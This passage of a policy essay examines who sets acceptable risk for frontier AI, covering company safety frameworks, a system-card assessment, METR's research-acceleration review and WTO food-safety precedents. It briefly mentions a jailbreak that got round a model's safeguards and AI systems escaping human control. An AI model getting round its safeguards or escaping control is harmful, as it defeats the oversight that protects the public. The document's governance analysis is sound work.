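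At the three best-known companies, senior staff decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 gave this decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board. The company replaced that version in February 2026 but kept the decision in-house. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a group of employees advises on safeguards, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies. Outsiders may test a model or comment on the results, but none of the three frameworks gives them a vote on whether the risk is acceptable.

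### How much risk the companies say they accept

If developers are to decide what risk is acceptable, they should at least be able to state their decision. Stelling and colleagues, at the research group SaferAI, looked for such statements in the frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

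The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The table gives the overall scores, the scores for analysis and evaluation, and the scores for defining a risk tolerance, which is part of analysis and evaluation.

| Company | Overall | Analysis and evaluation | Defining risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
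| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | below 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | below 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | below 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | below 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | below 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | below 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | below 10% |

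Some companies did describe the harm they wanted to prevent. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But no company gave the highest probability of such a harm that it would accept before stopping, which Jones calls *d*\*. A company that accepts a one-in-100 chance of 100 deaths and one that accepts a one-in-a-million chance could publish the same threshold, though the first accepts 10,000 times the risk.

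Google DeepMind acknowledged that its thresholds for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, had no explicit acceptance criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic let themselves judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, Anthropic's own model would add little to the risk, so it might lower its requirements. Judging marginal risk this way lets the least careful company influence how much risk the others accept.

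No company documented how it had set its risk tolerance. Eleven of the 12 scored at or near zero for seeking outside guidance, and Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and industry forums. All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments, some after the summit, so they had promised to take input and explain their thresholds. They may have consulted governments privately, but a government reading the frameworks could not tell whose views had counted. Six other signatories, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, had published no framework.

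The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a vague document. SaferAI chose the weights and had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But companies don't need mature science to describe an unacceptable outcome. Meta scored 75% for describing such outcomes in words, and the others could have done the same.

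### Limits in older industries

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, compared frontier AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in those four industries. In aviation, American and European regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which in practice means less than about once in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer does most of the analysis to show that its design meets that figure, so the regulator can set the limit without knowing how to design an aircraft.

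Regulators can also be quick when they have enough staff and have settled the procedure in advance. In 2020 the FDA authorised the first American covid vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the manufacturers applied, a shorter wait than the delay Anthropic chose for its own model.

The comparison is seriously limited because aircraft engineers can combine the measured failure rates of pumps and cables, while nobody has such figures for a model that might help a terrorist or escape human control. If a government wrote a "one in a billion" limit into an AI law today, it would have no reliable way to check whether a model met it. It could still set cruder limits, such as barring developers from releasing models with certain listed abilities unless specified safeguards are in place.

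In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in April 2026, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues treat how to determine risk acceptance as an unsettled question. They survey each stage of risk management and ask whether its problems come from missing science, conflict with established methods or poor implementation. They warn that some emerging AI safety practices may undermine established risk management. In the standards they draw on, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies or analyses any particular risk. A developer that sets its criteria after seeing the test results could fit them to a model it has already paid for.

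### The physicists at Brookhaven

Scientists have judged before whether their own work could cause a catastrophe. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start a collider that would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people worried that the collisions might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert everything they touched and eventually consume the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate, including Wit Busza, who led an experiment at the collider.

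They found no credible danger. They argued on theoretical grounds that dangerous strangelets would need an unlikely combination of properties. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, though some of the collisions resemble those in the collider. The physicists used this kind of evidence to calculate upper limits on the chance of disaster. Three others at CERN, the European laboratory that planned similar experiments, used evidence from the stars to calculate a limit of one in 50 million.

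In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent criticised both groups for treating these limits as reassuring. He calculated the expected deaths by multiplying each limit by the world's population, then about six billion. A one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone gives 120 expected deaths, and the Brookhaven group's most cautious limit, about one in 100,000, gives 60,000. Few people would approve a physics experiment expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent argued that, to be consistent with existing radiation policy, the chance of catastrophe should be no more than about one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

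These figures were upper limits, not estimates, so the real risk could have been zero. The Brookhaven physicists also had their theoretical argument. The collider started in 2000 and did no harm. That outcome does not refute Kent's argument, because people would almost always survive a one-in-50-million risk, whether or not they were right to take it.

His criticism did not depend on a mistake in the physics. The physicists were probably the best people to calculate the limit, but that skill did not equip them to judge whether it was low enough, and they did not compare it with the risks that society accepts elsewhere. Frontier developers are in a weaker position because they have no evidence comparable to the Moon's survival through billions of years of similar collisions, and they have far more money at stake.

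### What developers have offered to give up

Developers have begun to accept outside checks. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

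The dates came in December, after the administration's AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

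The accord moves part of the assessment, checking whether the controls work, from the company to outside auditors. An auditor could report that a control fails one time in 20, but the company and its board would still decide whether that was good enough. Companies must hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and the companies will set those standards themselves. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The accord gives no role to other countries.

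Amodei asks for much more in his November essay. He proposes a law with five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and rules to pace the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the essay, adds detail on how some of these would work. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test frontier models. A qualified agency would block a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. It could stop a training run as well as a release, an arrangement Parekh calls something close to a licence to train.

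Under this arrangement, developers would still assess their own models, but official testers would too, and the government would make the final decision on whether the risk was acceptable. Anthropic had moved towards this position gradually. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* had asked for government power to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

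Amodei's reasons also weaken the case for leaving the decision to developers. He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a six-week delay very expensive. A company that wants to take less risk therefore loses ground to its rivals, and a rule that binds them all would remove much of that disadvantage. Until such a law exists, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. The company chose this stricter limit and can drop it. OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. According to Parekh, they named no government role and no means of enforcement, so their proposal would still leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

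Critics doubt that even Amodei's plan would make the risk as small as he suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A government agency might also depend on the companies for its methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found this weakness in another proposed framework. The framework had no agreed ways to measure several of the main dangers, and left a government body to develop them later with the firms it would be assessing. It also attached legal duties to "severe risk" without defining the term.

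The United States has already overruled a developer's judgment that the remaining risk was acceptable, without such a law. In June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then shut off access after the Trump administration put export controls on them. The writer Mike Masnick reported that a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, prompted the controls, and that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

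Other countries would gain little from a stronger American regulator. Amodei means his principles to apply also to laws outside the United States, so Brazil could adopt them and refuse to let a company sell a model there, but it could not stop a training run in Texas. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that Amodei says little about international coordination, which Lifland's group thinks is necessary because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei did call for coordination with China in an earlier essay, but that would add one more frontier power to the decision and leave out the countries without a frontier developer.

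American control could even reduce what those countries know. The Trump administration had not published its framework for frontier models by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a country with its own testing institute could lose the chance to examine an American model before release.

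## Can an AI risk estimate be stated without deciding what is acceptable?

Most governments learn about a frontier model's dangers from its system card, a document the developer publishes with the model to describe its tests. Under limited deference, a government would accept the test findings but set aside the developer's view of whether the risk is acceptable. Recent assessments suggest that the two are fairly easy to separate at the last step, when the developer judges the risk from its evidence. Separating them is much harder during testing, because the assessors have already decided which mistakes to guard against.

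### One assessment from start to finish

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is detailed enough for a reader to follow every step. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks for its user.

OpenAI started from a threat scenario in which the model helps a novice cause severe biological harm. With the company Gryphon Scientific, it wrote questions about five stages of making a biological weapon. It also used the biology results to classify the model's chemical abilities, because it thought a biological attack could do more damage than a chemical one. OpenAI had therefore ranked two kinds of harm before it ran any tests.

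OpenAI ran the capability tests on a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests and compared the results with those of human scientists.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Above 40%, but no better than earlier models | 40% on average |
| Repairing faulty laboratory protocols | Below 42%, but the best of the models tested | 42% for the median scientist, 54% for the experts' consensus |
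| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | Between 63% and 80% | 63% for a scientist at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' consensus |

Whether the model was as good as an expert depended on the test, which expert it was compared with, and how OpenAI cleaned the data. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3, an older model, scored 43% on the protocol test, one point above the median scientist. After doing more to exclude answers that a model could look up online, OpenAI put o3 below the median.

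Partway through testing by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, the agent stopped making long searches and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on some questions then fell below o3's. On ten hard questions that needed a thorough literature search, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI described all its test results as a lower bound on what the model could do. Nobody can measure how far above that bound the model's true ability is, and an assessor who is more afraid of missing a danger will assume a larger gap.

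OpenAI asked seven specialists to use the model for three to five hours each and judge the harm it might do in the real world. They thought it would help graduate students and researchers from other fields most. Beginners would still need laboratory skills, and some of the model's errors could set back a fairly experienced person by months. But OpenAI worded its threshold in terms of novices, which left out the people the specialists thought would gain most. Nobody estimated how many more attacks the model would cause or how many people would die.

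Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusals, strict rules and a system that flagged suspicious requests so that experts could review them. Developers can measure how safeguards perform against known attacks, but the result depends on which attacks they try. The model gave no unsafe answers on OpenAI's older set of prompts about violent wrongdoing, but about 7% of its answers were unsafe on a newer, harder set.

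Finally, OpenAI announced that it would treat the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The table lists what goes into each step of such an assessment.

| Step | What assessors measure | What they assume | What depends on which mistake they fear more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Past attacks, if there are any | Who the attacker is and how they would proceed | Which unlikely scenarios to leave out |
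| Capability test | Scores on questions and tasks | That the test resembles the real work and brings out the model's full ability | When to stop testing |
| Real-world harm | Very little beyond experts' ratings | How far a higher score makes an attack more likely | Whether to use a middle estimate or a pessimistic one |
| Effect of safeguards | How many known attacks they stop | How skilled future attackers will be | How many failures to expect from attacks nobody has tried |
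| Final statement | Nothing new | That the earlier steps are sound | How much doubt is acceptable before calling the model safe |

Some developers also plan to present their evidence as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given setting. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks. Because the main claim of a safety case is that the risk is acceptable, a state that accepts the whole argument also accepts the developer's risk tolerance. The state could accept the supporting claims and reject the main one, but only if the developer has explained how they connect. The paper criticises one published template because it gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument linking that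 evidence to the claim.

### An invented trial

A hypothetical trial illustrates the choice between mistakes. Suppose an institute recruits 100 people with no laboratory training and gives them a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as growing a dangerous virus. Fifty use only the internet, and 10 of them succeed. The other 50 can also use an AI model, and 16 of them succeed.

The success rates are 20% and 32%, so the gain is 12 percentage points. With groups this small, some of the gain could be luck. The standard error of the difference is

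√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 50) ≈ 0.087

or 8.7 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the result, from roughly −5 to 29 points. The data are therefore compatible with a model that makes people slightly worse at the task and with one that more than doubles their chance of success.

Two governments could use the same data correctly and disagree about whether the model passes. One might call a model dangerous only if a trial shows that it helps, and this model would pass because the interval includes zero. The other might call a model safe only if the trial rules out a gain of 20 points, and this model would fail because the interval extends to 29.

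Each rule can lead to a mistake, and no statistical method can determine which mistake is worse. If the true gain were 20 points, a trial of this size would fail to show any gain about 40% of the time, and the first government would allow a dangerous model. If the model gave no help at all, the second government would reject it about 30% of the time.

Which government is more cautious depends on the size of the trial. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to a range of about 7 to 17 points. The first government would then reject the model, because the trial shows a gain, and the second would admit it, because the trial rules out a gain of 20 points. The two rules differ both in how large a gain counts as dangerous and in who has to prove it.

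If the institute publishes the interval without a verdict, each state can apply its own rule. This is Jeffrey's reply to the argument from inductive risk, and it works well here. The institute could also publish probabilities. If it treats all gains as equally likely before the trial, the trial result implies a 92% chance that the model helps at all and an 18% chance that it adds more than 20 points. The starting assumption is disputable, but a state can replace it and redo the calculation.

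A state cannot change the choices the institute made before it collected the data. Suppose the comparison group had used last year's model as well as the internet, and 13 of them had succeeded. The gain would be six points instead of 12, and nobody could calculate that from the published interval. The gain might also have been larger for graduate students than for beginners, as OpenAI's specialists expected, or for people with a month to practise than for people with an afternoon. The institute could add a third group to test a second baseline, but only if it decided to do so before the trial. A state that asked afterwards would need someone to run the trial again.

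### Three decisions made under doubt

Anthropic faced a similar choice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards for any model that crossed a capability threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" that threshold. The company had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, it had not established that Opus 4 needed the safeguards but could not rule this out, so it applied them.

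Like the second government's rule in the invented trial, this rule put the burden of proof on anyone claiming the model was safe. Its drawbacks were modest. Anthropic expected its filters to need some extra computing power and occasionally block a legitimate question. It also tightened security, using more than 100 controls to prevent theft of the model.

Anthropic said it also acted early so that it could develop and refine the protections before it needed them. That was a sensible way to manage risk, but it had no bearing on how dangerous Opus 4 was. A foreign ministry that read the model's new safety level as a measurement of danger would have misunderstood it. Anthropic also judged whether the new safeguards were good enough. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published with sensitive details removed, argues that they met the company's own standard.

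OpenAI reached a similar decision about ChatGPT agent two months later, but by different reasoning. It rates a model "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this but would take a precautionary approach. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it. Fortune quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". That moral judgment is appropriate for someone deciding on safeguards, but a state should not mistake the rating for a finding that the model could help a novice. OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking the same rating for the same reason.

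OpenAI did not apply this caution to every danger. In the same system card, it placed ChatGPT agent below its "High" threshold for cyberattacks, although it described those test results too as a probable lower bound. The evidence was different, since the model could not break into a simulated company network even with hints. Precaution probably has little influence unless the results are close to a threshold.

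### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 depended on a forecast. Its policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to meet this threshold is for capabilities to improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate. Automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling in pace, and the trend must seem likely to speed up progress even more. The doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it.

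In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. It gave a private version of the report to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just under two and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. "Less than two" and "about two" both accurately describe 1.97, but someone who read only the first would be much less likely to ask whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

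METR then made its own assessment. From August to October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or near 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

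The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many tests. The estimate changed with the models and methods analysts used.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without its latest unreleased models | About 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with those models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 |
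| METR's full range under alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Mowshowitz (2026) gives the first figure in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and points out that people who looked only at public models could easily have concluded that progress was not speeding up. METR suggested that the other figure, 1.4, may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

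METR's main interval runs from below two to above two, so the rules from the invented trial would again give opposite verdicts. A company that had to prove a doubling before acting would carry on as normal, while one that had to rule out a doubling would treat the threshold as crossed. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, judged from the public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

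On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the prospectus concerned the company's future research.

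There is good reason to act on expectations, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the company has already done the research that produced it, and a rule that requires proof may come too late. But outsiders have to take the forecast on trust. The prospectus did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, and Anthropic had METR remove the company's forecasts, among other material, from the public assessment. Even if a foreign government accepted that Anthropic expected a doubling, it could not check whether the expectation was reasonable or apply a stricter rule to the same forecast.

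Setting a threshold also requires choosing which quantity it measures. Suppose research depends equally on people's work and on computing power for experiments, so that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each. With no extra computing power, discoveries would come two to three times as fast only if people's work became four to nine times as productive. Cotra uses this reasoning to estimate that doubling overall progress now requires about a tenfold boost to researchers' work. Anthropic would have met a threshold of doubled productivity much sooner than one of doubled progress. A government that hears only that the company has crossed "the threshold for acceleration" needs to know whether that threshold refers to productivity or progress.

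### When a rival changes the result

All three decisions compared a model with a baseline. For Opus 4, Anthropic aimed to block weapons help beyond what was already possible "without large language models". That baseline does not change when a rival releases a model. Developers can also measure marginal risk against other models on the market, and the frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 let the companies consider competitors' conduct when setting safeguards.

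In the invented trial above, 20% of beginners succeed with the internet alone and 32% with the model. If a rival releases an equally helpful model with no safeguards, beginners can reach 32% without the original model, so its marginal risk falls from 12 points to zero although nobody has changed it. The rival can make the same argument about its own model, since the original is also available. Both companies could then truthfully report that their model adds nothing to the risk, even though a beginner's chance of success has risen by 12 points.

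A company can reasonably defend this method by arguing that if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one product will annoy honest customers and stop hardly any attacks. But this is true only while the rival's model remains available and just as easy for attackers to use. If the rival adds strong safeguards a month later, the first model's marginal risk returns to 12 points, and nobody will notice unless they repeat the assessment.

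The marginal figure also measures only the difference a company's own release will make. The company wants to know this, but a health ministry deciding how many hospital beds to prepare needs to know the total danger from every model the country's enemies could use. Raman and colleagues recommend judging whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial by comparing it with an "appropriate" base case, but which base case is appropriate depends on the decision. Developers could report the total as well as the marginal figure, so that a rival's carelessness would not make the danger look smaller.

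### Putting numbers on the harm

Capability tests do not show how much damage a model will do. Several groups of researchers tried to fill this gap in 2025 with quantitative risk models. Ziosi and colleagues describe one method, by Murray and others:

1. Choose a few representative scenarios, such as a criminal gang using AI to hold small businesses' data to ransom.
2. Break each scenario into a series of events with numbers attached, such as how many gangs try and how often they succeed.
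3. Estimate those numbers for a world without AI.
4. Use test scores and other indicators to estimate how AI changes them.
5. Combine the results into an overall estimate of the risk.

A related team applied this method to nine kinds of cyber risk. Rodriguez and others instead estimated how much AI reduces the cost of the hardest steps in an attack. In their April 2026 survey, Ziosi and colleagues still considered risk modelling for frontier AI immature compared with that for nuclear power.

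Where records are missing, modellers have to ask experts. In the widely used Delphi method, each expert privately gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, reads the others' anonymous answers and reasons, then revises. This prevents the most senior person from dominating the discussion, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody in the group has. Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied when such polling suits frontier AI.

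The resulting ranges can be very wide. Suppose, for example, that experts expect 100 gangs to make two attempts a year each, with a 1% chance of success and $50 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives $100 million of damage a year. But the experts think each of the four numbers could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the total could be wrong by a factor of about nine, giving a range from $11 million to $900 million. If the errors are all in the same direction, perhaps because the experts all overestimate defences, the total could be wrong by a factor of 81, giving a range from about $1 million to $8 billion.

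When the experts have no evidence on whether the errors are related, a modeller who most fears understating the danger has a reason to choose the wider range, even though the choice looks technical. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may suggest only "a very broad plausible range" and so may not help anyone draw a clear line.

In Murray's method, the modellers estimate the risk and leave others to decide at a later stage whether it is acceptable, as defenders of the division would want. Whether the modellers keep to that division in practice depends on how they present the estimate. The European Union's Code of Practice allows a developer to express a risk as a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, or simply as "moderate" or "critical". A state can compare the percentages with its own limits, but it can do little with the word "critical"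 unless it knows what the developer considers critical.

The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements to the model and attackers who bypass the safeguards. Before adding its own margin, a state needs to know whether the estimate already includes this one.

### The judgments a state can take back

Some of these judgments are easy to hand over to a state, while others have already shaped the evidence before the state sees it.

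| What a state can do | Judgments | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make the judgment itself | The pass mark, the burden of proof, the safety margin, whether to act on forecasts | It can apply its own rule to the published results |
| Learn what the assessors chose | The threat scenario, the participants, the effort spent, the test questions, the baseline | A different choice would require a new test, and so access to the model |
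| Probably never find out | Why a tester stopped looking, how graders treated borderline answers, which scenarios nobody proposed, how assessors weighed secret evidence | Nobody wrote it down, or the developer withheld it |

Good practice can let others make judgments that the assessor would otherwise make for them. If an institute tests against two baselines, each state can choose between them. If graders record every borderline answer, a reviewer can recount the results under a stricter standard. Secrecy has the opposite effect. Anthropic gave only its verdict on acceleration, although its policy made it possible to publish a forecast with its uncertainty, which any state could have compared with its own limit.

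METR's assessment included all of these kinds of judgment. Outsiders can apply their own cut-off to its interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They can also see that METR used well-specified tasks, though they cannot tell what messier work would have shown. But METR's view that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration rested largely on evidence the public cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, and that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations". Two careful readers of the same documents could therefore have reached different figures.

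Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, and a state worried about the speed of AI development might agree with it. METR reduced the damage by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgment.

They also need to know what might influence that judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Many outside assessors are less independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope of the work and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

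Outside review can reveal some hidden judgments. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that the company had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. A government that had simply accepted the report's conclusion would not have known that it was inadequately supported.

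### Several teams and one model

The examples so far show that value choices can change an assessment, but not how much they usually do. An experiment could measure this by having six teams test the same model with equal access, time and money. Three teams would assume that a dangerous ability is present until tests rule it out, and the other three would assume that it is absent until tests show it. Each team would publish its data, uncertainty and verdict, then reanalyse another team's data under the opposite assumption.

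If all six teams report similar intervals and differ only in their verdicts, values mainly affect the verdicts. States could defer to the experts' estimates and apply their own rules, much as defenders of the division propose. If the teams with the cautious default also report higher estimates, perhaps because they tried harder to bring out the dangerous ability, the choice of which mistake to avoid has affected the measurements too, and states would need to agree on the default before testing started. If teams with the same default disagree widely, the cause must be skill, chance or unrecorded choices, and public rules on defaults would not remove that disagreement.

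Six teams are too few to reveal small differences, so the experiment would need repeating on other models. The developer would also have to give several outside groups a version of the model without its safeguards, which increases the risk of theft. METR needed 11 weeks for a single assessment, and a model may have a successor by the time six teams finish. The teams could reduce both problems by testing an older model, since the purpose would be to learn about assessment, not to approve a release. States without a frontier developer could pay for one or two of the teams and choose their defaults, and so see first-hand how much the choice matters.

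## Can each state keep its own risk tolerance when the danger is shared?

If testers could give every government a risk estimate with no hidden value choices in it, each government could compare the estimate with its own risk tolerance and accept or refuse the model. Countries have handled dangerous food in roughly this way since 1995, under a trade treaty that is the closest legal precedent for limited deference. The treaty works, with some difficulty, because a country can turn food away at its border, which it cannot do with a pandemic or an AI system that has escaped human control.

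### How food law divides the work

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* covers national rules that protect people, animals and plants from contaminated food, pests and disease. It does not apply to AI. The agreement lets each member choose its "appropriate level of protection", which many members call the acceptable level of risk. A member may choose a higher level of protection than the international standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission provide.

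In return, a government must base its rules on a risk assessment and may not keep them without sufficient scientific evidence. It also may not restrict trade more than its chosen level of protection requires. For example, a government that tolerates one illness in a million could ban a pesticide that causes five in a million, but could not ban a harmless one to protect its farmers from competition. It must also avoid setting arbitrarily different levels for comparable dangers if the differences discriminate against other members or disguise a trade barrier. A similar rule for AI would stop a government from banning a foreign model over a danger that it accepts in a domestic one.

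A country may act provisionally on the information it has when the evidence is insufficient, as long as it looks for more and reviews the rule within a reasonable time. This would suit a government that must decide about a barely tested model, but only if the developer let somebody collect the missing evidence.

### The hormone disputes

The agreement's first big test came when the United States and Canada challenged a ban by the European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The WTO panel separated the two tasks much as the 1983 committee had, treating risk assessment as a scientific examination of facts and assigning social value judgments to risk management. On appeal, in *EC – Hormones* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body rejected this reading. It pointed out that the agreement never mentions risk management, so the panel's distinction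 "has no textual basis".

The distinction affected which dangers the panel counted. Most of the studies had found the hormones safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. The Europeans argued that some farmers would not follow it and that inspectors would struggle to catch them. The panel classed this problem as risk management and left it out of the assessment. The Appellate Body called that a fundamental legal error, because an assessment should cover risk "in human societies as they actually exist". For AI, the equivalent danger is that a company forgets a safeguard it promised or a criminal finds a way round it. An estimate that assumes everybody follows the rules will be too low, and a state would have good reason to reject it.

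The Appellate Body also gave cautious governments some freedom in how they use science. A country can rely on an assessment by another member or an international organisation, as states without frontier developers are expected to do under limited deference. The assessment does not have to find that the risk reaches a minimum size. A government may even act in good faith on a minority opinion, if that opinion comes from qualified and respected scientists and reasonably supports the rule. This is more permissive than the version of limited deference in which a state must consider the whole range of expert opinion.

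The Europeans still lost because they had not suitably assessed the risk. Their general studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. They had almost no evidence on one hormone, and they complained about misuse without assessing how likely it was. A country can therefore set its tolerance at zero and still lose if it has no suitable assessment. A state that distrusted a foreign AI model would have the same problem unless it could test the model or persuade someone else to.

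The European side then gathered new evidence, including 17 studies, and adopted a new ban in 2003. It described its level of protection as "no (avoidable) risk" from gene-damaging substances that producers deliberately add to food. The United States and Canada kept their trade sanctions, and the dispute returned to the WTO.

In *US – Continued Suspension* (2008), the parties argued directly about whether a country's risk tolerance may influence its risk assessment. The Europeans said it could shape the instructions given to assessors. The Americans and Canadians accepted a limited role for it but wanted policy choices kept out of the science. The WTO Appellate Body ruled that an assessment "cannot be entirely isolated from the appropriate level of protection". A country that wants more protection than the international standard offers may need different research, so its risk tolerance can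 affect the scope or method of the assessment. But it must not make the work less rigorous or objective, or determine the result in advance.

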